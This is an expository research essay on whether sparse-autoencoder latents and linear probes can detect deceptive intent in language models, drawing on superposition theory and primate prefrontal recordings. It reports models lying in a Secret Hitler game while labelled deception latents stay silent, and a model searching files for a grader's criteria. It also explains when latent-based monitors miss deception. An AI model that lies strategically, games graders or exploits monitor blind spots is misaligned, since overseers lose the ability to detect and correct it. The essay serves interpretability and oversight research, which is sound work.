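# Deception as a Conjunction: Do Sparse Autoencoders Miss Safety-Relevant Concepts?

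## The question and the tools it depends on

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers for every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the model computes with them. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one thing a person could name, and that some entries matter for safety, such as an entry for deception that an overseer could watch while the model works.

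Neuroscience gives one reason a sparse autoencoder might miss a concept. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour, often respond to combinations of circumstances in ways that the sum of their responses to each circumstance doesn't explain. If a language model represented deceptive intent (the aim of making someone believe what one thinks is false) only as a combination of that kind, the autoencoder's dictionary of single directions might contain no entry for it. An overseer relying on that dictionary could then miss the deceptive intent.

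### A lie and a silent latent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, based a test on the board game Secret Hitler. Their prompt gives a model the secret role of Fascist Leader and an invented history of play, starting in the sixth round. The other players demand to know which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it admits its role and may win if it lies. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

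The team also examined the internals of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Each unit of an SAE is a *latent*, and latents in public collections usually carry short labels, which another language model writes after reading the passages where the latent is most active. The team searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty" and checked whether the latents they found activated. Those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. This is a clear example of the failure an overseer would fear, although the evidence is thin. The team ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and instructed the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies were hardly spontaneous.

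In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a monitor of this kind that ran during training. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and a few other concepts. Staff periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a chosen latent's maximum activation fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the latent had activated for harmless reasons, such as the model writing fiction about a deceiver. People read the worst of the remaining transcripts. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria a grader would use to score it.

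A monitor of this kind starts from active latents, so if a model lies while every watched latent is inactive, no person reads the transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic still relies on such methods more than before because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less.

Why, then, might a "deception" latent stay silent during a lie? There are three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

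1. The model has no such direction. It may not represent deceptive intent at all (it may simply be continuing a game speech the way such speeches go), or it may represent the intent in a form that no single direction captures. A better dictionary of directions would not help.
2. The dictionary lacks the direction or breaks it. The model has a usable direction for deceptive intent, but the SAE divides it among several narrower latents (*feature splitting*), leaves holes in a general latent where a narrower one has taken over (*feature absorption*), or gives it no latent at all (*omission*).
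3. The label is wrong. Some latent does track deceptive intent, but under another name, while the one with "deception" in its label responds to text about deception.

It is easy to underrate the chance that a latent is mislabeled. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found latents for lying and deception in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Labeling a latent by reading passages of text tends to conflate the three. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that, in their own case, the dictionary may fail to capture the mechanism of strategic lying or the labels may be inaccurate, but they do not settle which.

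### Activations, directions and superposition

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. For the text "the cat slept", a model has different activations at layer 20 for "cat" and "slept". Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The Gemma Scope dictionaries in the game experiment also take activations from the residual stream as input.

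A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space whose dot product with an activation measures a concept's presence. If a model has a direction for French, this dot product is large on French tokens and close to zero on English ones.

The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises the example. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, state it in their survey of the field, a direction in activation space can represent a concept. The dot product with that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version this holds for all concepts, so that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak version claims it only for some. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings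 and no universal law. (Much of the literature uses the word "feature" both for what a model represents and for the dictionary unit meant to capture it. Whether the two match is exactly what is in dispute, so "concept" here means what the model represents and "latent" the dictionary's unit.)

The hypothesis contains two claims that people often treat as one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. *Linear representation* concerns how the model writes: the activation is a sum

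$$f = \sum_i z_i a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is the vector that the model adds for it. *Linear accessibility* concerns reading: for each concept there is a vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $f$ returns $z_i$, up to a small error. The two vectors need not be the same. Take an activation with only two numbers, and let the model write "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These overlap, so reading "cat" along (1, 0) would pick up happiness as well. Reading along (1, −1) avoids the trouble, because its dot product with the "happy" vector is zero. A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 gives the activation (5, 3), and the reading is 5 − 3 = 2, as it should be.

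*Superposition* is the further hypothesis that a model packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has numbers. A vector of 4,000 numbers, for example, might hold directions for 100,000 concepts. This is possible because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular. The cost is interference. When $b_i$ gives a reading of exactly 1 on its own concept's vector, the full reading is

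$$\langle b_i, f\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean a dot product and the sum is noise from every other concept in the text. The noise stays small as long as few concepts are active together.

Garg and colleagues proved near-matching bounds on how many dimensions linear readers need. If at most $k$ out of $m$ concepts are active at once, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to recover all of them, and nearly that many are necessary. A nonlinear decoder can manage with about $k \log(m/k)$. With a hundred concepts active, the factor outside the logarithm is 10,000 for linear reading and 100 for nonlinear, ignoring constants. So linear reading can miss a concept that is an ordinary term in the sum, because there are too few dimensions for the number of active concepts. Failing to read deceptive intent along a direction is therefore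 not by itself evidence that the model holds it as a conjunction.

Recent work has challenged superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it, single neurons that respond to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But these objections mostly concern neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition in those neurons but still expects a similar compression in the residual stream, where the game experiment applied its SAEs.

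### Linear probes

If someone has examples of what they are looking for, they can search for a direction outright. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect a concept: collect activations from a thousand honest answers and a thousand lies, and fit the weights that best tell them apart. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the usual form,

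$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction that the probe learns, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. They also test a cruder probe whose direction is the average activation over deceptive answers minus the average over truthful ones, so only a threshold has to be fitted.

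Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites high scores for deception, from 0.96 to 0.999, in earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and then tested them on strategic deception that was not in the training data.

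A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The agent in those runs was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a replay of the transcript. The probe therefore detected GLM's recognition of Gemini's falsehoods rather than Gemini's intent to deceive.

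Even on the right model, a probe shows only that activations differ between two sets of examples, and the difference might be due to tone or topic. And a probe can find only what someone already knew to label.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE needs no labels, which is much of its appeal. It learns from a great mass of unlabelled activations and proposes its own list of directions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the *encoder* first turns an activation $h$, a vector of $D$ numbers, into $F$ latent values $s_1,\dots,s_F$:

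$$s_i = \max\left(0,\; e_i^\top h + c_i\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,F.$$

$e_i$ is the vector along which latent $i$ reads the activation, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and the maximum with zero (a function called ReLU) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Apart from that cut-off, then, each latent works like a linear probe for which nobody chose the target. The *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the latent values:

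$$\hat{h} = d_0 + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots + s_F d_F.$$

$\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $d_0$ is a constant vector that the SAE adds every time, and $d_i$ is the dictionary entry for latent $i$, the vector that it contributes when active. Training adjusts all these weights and offsets to make the *loss* small:

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname{mean}_{h}\left[\;|h-\hat{h}|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\bigl(s_1|d_1| + \dots + s_F|d_F|\bigr)\;\right].$$

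The mean is over the training activations, and bars around a vector denote its length. The term $|h-\hat{h}|^2$ is the squared error of the reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Each active latent adds to the penalty in proportion to the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. Without the factor $|d_i|$, the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by making latent values tiny and dictionary entries enormous. The penalty does not use the number of active latents directly because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

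The penalty favors descriptions with low total latent activation. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together at strength 1. Two latents, one for each concept, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, so merging them lowers the loss. The loss has no term for concepts or for what the model does with them. The description with the lowest penalty may also list the model's own concepts, but that depends on the data and has to be checked.

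Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that no latent captured.

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, a variant in which every latent has its own learned threshold. A latent's value is set to zero if it falls below the threshold and passes through in full if it is above. A latent that was silent in the game experiment was therefore below its threshold, but there may still have been a weak signal along its direction.

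Together, these two tools can help distinguish the possible explanations for a silent latent. If a linear probe on the activations separates lies from honest answers across many different settings, the model has a direction for deception, and the problem is in the dictionary or the label. A probe on the latent values can then help show which. If it succeeds with one or a few latents that have unexpected names, that suggests the labels are wrong, while if it needs a great many latents or fails outright, that suggests a problem with the dictionary.

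### The argument from cortex to dictionaries

The worry from neuroscience, set out in full, has four premises:

1. Cortex that supports flexible behaviour mixes variables nonlinearly. Its neurons respond to combinations of variables in ways that a sum of separate responses does not explain.
2. Language models do the same in their activations.
3. Deceptive intent has several parts, among them taking a statement to be false and aiming to have someone believe it. A model may therefore hold it only as a joint pattern, with no direction that works across contexts.
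4. Sparse dictionaries fail to recover such patterns.

From these it is supposed to follow that an overseer who watches latents may miss deceptive intent even when the model represents it.

The claim about cortex supports the claim about language models only by analogy. Researchers can examine a model's activations directly, so the argument could hold without the evidence from cortex or fail despite it. The argument also needs more than nonlinear mixing somewhere in a model. It needs the parts of deceptive intent to be mixed so thoroughly that no usable direction remains, since a model could mix those parts and still keep a direction for the whole. The premise about deceptive intent says "may", so the four premises together establish only a possibility, and experiments must determine how likely it is. An inactive latent can count as evidence for the argument only after someone has ruled out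 a wrong label and an ordinary defect in the dictionary, because either would produce the same inactivity in a model with a good direction for deceptive intent.

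## What it means to represent a concept only as a conjunction

The word "conjunction" has several meanings in this literature, and a linear probe could detect most of the things it describes. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, use "conjunctive coding" as another name for nonlinear mixed selectivity, the technical term for the mixing of variables seen in prefrontal neurons. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, apply "nonlinear mixed selectivity" to any departure from a simple sum. This includes a "grandmother cell", which responds to one combination and to none of its parts, and a neuron that responds to faces slightly more during one task than the separate effects of face and task would predict. Neither usage specifies whether a single direction can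 pick out the combination.

Someone who calls lying a conjunction might mean any of four things:

1. The concept has several conditions in its definition. A lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false and wants someone to believe. This concerns the meaning of the word, and a model could still hold "lie" as one simple vector.
2. A reader can work out the combination from two separate directions. The activation has one direction for "the model takes this to be false" and another for "the model wants someone to believe this", with nothing extra when both hold.
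3. The combination has a direction of its own. The activation contains an additional vector whenever both conditions hold.
4. Each context has its own pattern for the concept, and no direction works across contexts. One linear probe could detect lies in a board game and another could detect them in business email, but no single probe could do both.

Only the last is a *conjunction-only representation*, the one case in which a dictionary would have no general lying direction to learn. At best, it could learn a separate entry for each context.

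### A worked example

Let $a=1$ if the model takes a statement to be false and $a=0$ otherwise. Let $b=1$ if the model wants someone to believe the statement and $b=0$ otherwise. Suppose the activation is

$$x = a\,u + b\,v + g\,ab\,w,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $g$ is a number, zero or larger. The last piece, $g\,ab\,w$, is the *interaction term*: the part of an activation that appears only when two variables take particular values together. The four possible statements have these coordinates along $u$, $v$ and $w$:

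- a true sentence copied out as a grammar example: (0, 0, 0)
- a line of fiction: (1, 0, 0)
- a sincere answer: (0, 1, 0)
- a lie: (1, 1, $g$)

When $g=0$, there is no interaction. Adding the readings along $u$ and $v$ gives 0 for the grammar example, 1 for the fiction, 1 for the sincere answer and 2 for the lie, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the lie. If each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the threshold is about seven standard deviations from the nearest case. A linear probe would therefore detect lies almost perfectly, even though the model has computed nothing specific to lies. If both parts of deceptive intent have directions with steady readings, deceptive intent has a direction too, even though it is a conjunction.

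The AND of two linearly readable concepts may not itself be linearly readable if the strength of their readings varies between inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes two standards for reading a concept linearly. Under the weak standard, some flat boundary separates the cases where the concept is present from those where it is absent. Under the strict one, a linear readout returns 1 or 0 to within a small error on every input. Two concepts can meet the weak standard along perpendicular directions while their AND does not. Suppose one lie is at (0.1, 0.1) and another at (10, 10), with a fictional statement at (10, −0.1) and a sincere answer at (−0.1, 10). The first number is positive when the model takes the statement to be false, and the second is positive when it wants someone to believe the statement. The midpoint between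 the fictional statement and the sincere answer is (4.95, 4.95), which is also on the straight line between the two lies. Any flat boundary with both lies on one side therefore has the fictional statement or the sincere answer on that side as well. Hänni and colleagues proved that in some cases of this kind even another layer of neurons cannot make the AND separable.

XOR is true when exactly one of the two conditions holds, so it is true of the fiction and the sincere answer and false of the lie and the grammar example. No linear readout can compute it when $g=0$, because the representations of the fiction and the sincere answer then add up to $u+v$, and so do those of the lie and the grammar example. Any linear readout therefore gives the two pairs the same total, so it cannot put both members of one pair above a threshold and both members of the other below it.

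An interaction term removes the obstacle. XOR equals $a+b-2ab$, and the reading along $w$ is $g\,ab$, so the readout is

$$u\cdot x + v\cdot x - \tfrac{2}{g}\,(w\cdot x).$$

The smaller $g$ is, the more this readout has to magnify the coordinate along $w$, including its noise. At $g=0.1$ the weight is 20, and the noise of 0.05 per axis becomes $0.05\sqrt{1+1+20^2}\approx 1.0$. The correct values are 0 and 1 and the threshold is halfway between them, so the readout is wrong about 31% of the time. A probe that ignores $w$ and only checks whether $a+b$ exceeds 0.5 does better. It gets only the lie wrong, which is a 25% error rate if the four cases are equally common. The interaction term is therefore present at $g=0.1$ but too weak to be useful. At $g=0.5$ the weight falls to 4, the noise to 0.21 and the error rate to about 1%.

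### Combinations with directions of their own

A single neuron can produce an interaction term. Hänni and colleagues give the simplest construction, $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. With one such neuron per pair, a thousand concepts would need almost half a million neurons. They show that each neuron can be used for many pairs if few concepts are active at once. Each neuron detects whether at least two concepts from a random subset are active, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair recovers the AND of that pair. The number of neurons required then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of concepts.

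They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair linearly readable to within a small error. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a related result from a small trained network. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only what follows produced a similar pattern of readouts. The paper suggests that if concepts are sparse and their directions random enough, a linear readout can recover any Boolean combination of them with some error. So finding a direction for "false and meant to convince" would be weak evidence that a model uses that combination.

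### When no direction works

In the example, XOR with $g=0$ is represented only as a conjunction, with $b$ as the context. When the model doesn't want anyone to believe a statement, the value along $u$ equals XOR, which is 1 for the fiction and 0 for the grammar example. When the model does want someone to believe the statement, the value along $u$ is the opposite of XOR, giving 0 for the sincere answer and 1 for the lie. Each context therefore has a perfect probe for XOR, but the two probes point in opposite directions.

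The average activation is $(u+v)/2$ whether XOR is true or false. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that if the average activation is the same with and without a concept, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual loss for training probes. By convexity, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the average activation, which is the same for both classes, so guessing that value every time does at least as well.

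In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) produced something close to a conjunction-only concept in real activations. They took the vectors that image models produce for chest X-rays and used LEACE to remove the direction that showed whether the patient had a chest tube. A classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Because the erasure removed the overall direction, the result doesn't show that models learn such representations on their own.

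For deceptive intent to have this form, whatever indicates a lie in one context would have to indicate honesty in another. A milder possibility is a patchwork, in which lies add a vector $w_1$ in board games, a perpendicular vector $w_2$ in business email, and so on for $K$ contexts. The sum of these vectors detects lies in all $K$ contexts, but its noise is $0.05\sqrt{K}$, which reaches 0.5 at a hundred contexts, and it detects nothing in a new context. A direction technically exists, but it is little better than none for an overseer who can't foresee every context in which a model might lie.

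A model that represents XOR only as a conjunction can have exactly the same activations at this layer as a model that represents $a$ and $b$ but has never computed XOR. We therefore need evidence besides these activations to show that a model represents the combination at all.

### Four arrangements of four points

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures of how far a direction generalizes, and both apply equally well to language models.

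*Cross-condition generalization* is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions absent from its training data. In the example, one could train a decoder for $a$ on the fiction and the grammar example, then test it on the lie and the sincere answer. The score is the average over all choices of training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test because it only holds out more examples of the conditions the decoder was trained on.

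*Shattering dimensionality* is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Four points have three such splits, which here correspond to $a$, $b$ and XOR. (Eight points have 35.)

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the measures with four arrangements. The table gives idealised scores with little noise, counting an unreadable split as 0.5.

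| Arrangement | Generalization for $a$ | Generalization for $b$ | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Clustered by $a$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Square | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Distorted square | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the random arrangement, the four statements sit at unrelated points in a high-dimensional space. A decoder trained on all four can learn any split, but the line from the grammar example to the fiction is unrelated to the line from the sincere answer to the lie, so a decoder trained on one pair performs at chance on the other, as in the patchwork case. In the clustered arrangement, the fiction and the lie share one location and the two true statements share another, so $a$ generalizes perfectly and no other variable is readable. The square is the worked example with $g=0$, where both variables have general directions and XOR is unreadable.

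The distorted square has a moderate interaction term, say $g=0.5$, which lifts the lie out of the plane that contains the other three points. A flat boundary can split four points that don't share a plane in any way, so XOR becomes readable. The direction for $a$ changes little. A decoder trained on the fiction and the grammar example learns $u$, while one trained on the lie and the sincere answer learns $u+0.5w$, which is about 27 degrees away, with a threshold of 0.625. This second decoder also classifies the other pair correctly, with readings of 1 for the fiction and 0 for the grammar example.

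The decoder carries over until $g=1$, where its threshold, which is $(1+g^2)/2$ in general, reaches the fiction's reading of 1. But with noise of 0.05, the general directions survive and the combination is also readable over a broad range of $g$. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distortions allows both, and they saw both together in recordings from monkeys. Evidence that a network mixes variables nonlinearly is therefore poor evidence that it lacks general directions.

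Very strong mixing can even make a combination easier to decode. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of neurons that respond to a colour, a shape and the XOR of the two. When each neuron's sensitivities to the three were random, decoders for all three performed at chance on new conditions. When neurons responded only to the XOR, the XOR decoder generalized perfectly, while decoders for colour and shape did worse than chance because their directions reversed from one condition to the other. If deceptive intent were the combination in a population like that, it would have a clearer direction than its parts, and a linear probe would miss the parts instead.

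### Testing for a conjunction-only concept

The most direct test is to train one probe per context and another on all contexts pooled. If the separate probes succeed and the pooled one fails, the concept looks conjunction-only. Both parts of the test are necessary because a pooled AUROC of 0.5 can hide good discrimination within subgroups, as He and colleagues point out. The test misses the patchwork, where the pooled probe succeeds on every context in its training data. It can also mislead when the mix of contexts is uneven. If three quarters of the statements in the example have $b=0$, a pooled probe that only reads $u$ gets XOR right three quarters of the time and seems to have found something general. The pooled probe may also fail only because of interference from superposition.

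Training on all contexts but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each context detects a patchwork, which scores at chance. A reversed direction scores below chance. Ordinary accuracy can't replace this test because it can improve without the direction becoming much more general. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), language models played a guessing game with made-up words in which the rules periodically reversed without notice. In sessions where a model inferred the reversal from a single mistake, the hidden rule, the response and the outcome were all easier to read from its activations, but it was mainly the hidden rule whose direction also became more general.

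A failure on the omitted context can still be misleading in two ways. First, the direction may generalize while the threshold doesn't. If wanting to convince someone added $v+2u$ to the activation instead of $v$, the sincere answer would have a value of 2 along $u$ and the lie a value of 3. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would classify both as false, although it ranks them correctly. Scoring by AUROC within the omitted context avoids this. Second, the training contexts may be too narrow. At $g=2$, a decoder for $a$ trained only on the lie and the sincere answer fails on the fiction, even though the value along $u$ equals $a$ in all four cases. Failing the test therefore shows only that the direction found does not generalize. It is plausible that no better direction exists only if the decoder was trained on many varied contexts.

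Another measure, Bernardi and colleagues' *parallelism score*, compares the directions themselves. It is the average cosine of the angles between a variable's directions in different conditions, using the pairing of conditions that gives the highest average. The score requires no trained decoder, but it doesn't reliably predict generalization. Even when the directions are parallel, a decoder may fail to generalize if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, or if the shape of the noise interferes with decoding. Perpendicular directions may still have a common readout, such as the sum over the patchwork.

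A nonlinear probe can recover XOR from the plain square, so a large gap between nonlinear and linear probes is another sign of a conjunction-only concept. But the probe may be computing the combination itself, from parts that the model never combined. Testing whether the model uses the combination requires changing the activations and observing the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about what a network represents by strength. A successful probe supports one of the weaker claims, while the stronger ones require an intervention with a measured effect on behaviour.

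Zeng and Wang intervened more broadly by training models to keep the direction for each task variable consistent across conditions. The share of sessions in which a model inferred the reversal rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, which is evidence that general directions play a role in this task. For deceptive intent, the corresponding experiment would take the direction for lying from one context, add it to activations in another, and check whether the model starts to deceive. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the added vector might have been too small or applied at the wrong layer. A positive result would show that the direction can cause deception in the new context, but the model might normally lie there through a different mechanism.

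## Nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The claim that flexible cortex mixes variables nonlinearly comes mostly from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. A thin electrode beside a neuron picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. The neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes per second. The experimenter varies two things, such as where a spot appears on a screen and whether an earlier spot appeared in the same place, and compares the firing rate across the combinations.

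Suppose a neuron fires 10 times per second for a spot on the left and 20 times for one on the right, whether or not the spot matches the earlier one. This neuron has *classical* (or *pure*) selectivity because its firing depends only on location. If a match adds 5 spikes per second on either side, giving 15 and 25, the neuron mixes the two variables linearly. But if it fires 10 and 20 times for spots that don't match and 20 and 10 times for spots that do, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because adding an effect of location to an effect of matching can't reproduce all four rates. The usual test, a two-way analysis of variance, estimates the two separate effects and checks whether the remainder, called the interaction, is larger than chance differences between trials would produce.

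### What mixing could be good for

Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of the prefrontal neurons that electrodes happen to sample. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out in *Why neurons mix* that if each neuron served only one task, two or three tasks would use up the monkey's prefrontal cortex. So neurons probably take part in several tasks.

Their main argument is about what a downstream neuron can compute from its inputs. To a first approximation, that neuron is a linear decoder: it adds up its inputs with different weights and fires if the total passes a threshold. How much it can compute depends on the *dimensionality* of its input, which is the number of independent axes needed to locate the population's average firing rates in all conditions of a task. A task with two variables of ten values each has 100 conditions. Neurons with pure selectivity can supply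 nine axes for each variable and one for the overall level of firing, which makes 19 however many neurons there are. Neurons that mix the variables linearly add no axes, because their responses are weighted sums of the pure ones. Nonlinear mixing can raise the number to 100, provided that different neurons mix the variables differently. The number of ways a linear decoder can sort the conditions into two groups grows exponentially with the number of axes.

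High dimensionality can also make a decoder generalize poorly. A decoder trained on a few noisy examples may learn a boundary that depends on irrelevant detail and fails on new examples. Discarding the irrelevant axes first would prevent this. Fusi and colleagues therefore expect the best representation for a task that depends on one variable to contain only that variable. The theory predicts nonlinear mixing where a decision depends on several variables together, but gives no reason to expect it everywhere.

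### Two objects, two tasks and 24 conditions

The three authors and four colleagues had tested the theory in 2013 on recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four (A to D), one after the other, with a delay after each. In some blocks of trials it then had to release a bar when a test sequence matched the one it had seen. In others it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the right order within a display of three. Four first objects, three second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions. One neuron fired most when C was the first object, and its response to C was stronger in the recognition task. Another fired mainly when A or D was the second object, but only in the recall task and only after C.

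To find out how much information such combinations carry, the team removed classical selectivity from the data. For a variable such as the task, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average response was the same in recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Before this step, a decoder could identify the task and both objects with close to 100% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy for the task started at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons.

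This analysis shows that combinations carry information about the task, but not that the task lacks a general direction in the intact cortex. The ordinary signal was present until the team erased it by equalizing the averages. In doing so, the team produced something close to a conjunction-only variable, much as He and colleagues did with chest tubes in X-rays.

The team also measured dimensionality. They estimated how many of the possible two-way groupings of the conditions a linear decoder could learn and then reproduce on new trials, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number. Counting axes directly would give too high a number, because noise pushes points off any plane they share. As they included more neurons, the dimensionality during the delay after the second object levelled off near 24, the maximum. Estimates beyond 237 neurons included artificial ones, made by swapping the object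 labels on recorded neurons, so they assume that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions. This agrees with the counting argument, which allows three axes for the first object, three for the second, one for the task and one for the overall level. Eight dimensions allow at most 256 groupings ($2^8$), compared with about 16.8 million ($2^{24}$) for 24 dimensions.

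A population of "grandmother cells", each firing in only one of the 24 conditions, would have the same dimensionality. The team ruled out this explanation because the recorded activity was dense, with neurons typically active in many conditions, and the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the high dimensionality.

Dimensionality dropped when the monkeys made mistakes. The team could test this only in the recall task, where 121 neurons had enough error trials. The estimate was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify both objects equally well on both kinds of trial, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. The gap in dimensionality remained after subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared after subtracting the nonlinear part. This suggests that the monkeys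 needed the nonlinear part to turn their memories into the right eye movements, though the evidence is only a correlation. Lapses of attention, for example, might disturb both the nonlinear responses and the behaviour.

A dimensionality of 24 does not determine whether the variables have general directions. Both the random arrangement and the distorted square in the previous section allow every grouping, but only the distorted square has directions that carry over from one condition to another.

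### A hidden rule and its general direction

Bernardi and colleagues measured both properties in the same neurons. Two monkeys learned to release a button for two abstract images and keep holding it for two others. Correct responses to two of the four images earned juice. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two. Each set of rules was a *context*, which the monkeys had to infer from what happened.

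The monkeys did infer it. After a switch, they usually got the first image wrong, but they then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They seem to have used one unexpected outcome to update all four rules.

Two contexts with four images each make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the context, the value (reward or no reward) and the action. Bernardi and colleagues computed shattering dimensionality, which is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all 35 splits. They also tested each of the three variables for cross-condition generalization. They recorded from the hippocampus, which supports memory, and from two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The table covers two 900-millisecond periods. The earlier one ends just before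 the neurons could respond to a new image, so any value or action decoded from it belongs to the previous trial.

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Variables that generalized before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
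| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Variables that generalized after the image | context, value, action | value, action | value, action, context very weakly |

All three areas thus had general directions for several variables, and a linear decoder could also read most of the other splits. To check that linear mixing could not produce these numbers, Bernardi and colleagues simulated populations in which the eight conditions sat at the corners of a perfect box, with sides that reproduced the measured generalization. In each area, the real neurons had a higher shattering dimensionality than any of 100 such simulations. The cortical arrangement is therefore a distorted box in which the general directions remain usable.

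The context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is an exception and the best evidence in these recordings for the worry about missed concepts. After the image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions could still read the context with about 0.9 accuracy, but a decoder that had to generalize to new conditions performed at chance. The monkey has to combine the context with the image to choose an action during this period, so nonlinear mixing of the two is a plausible cause. Bernardi and colleagues could not test that directly because the decision was too quick to isolate, and their window includes activity from after the choice.

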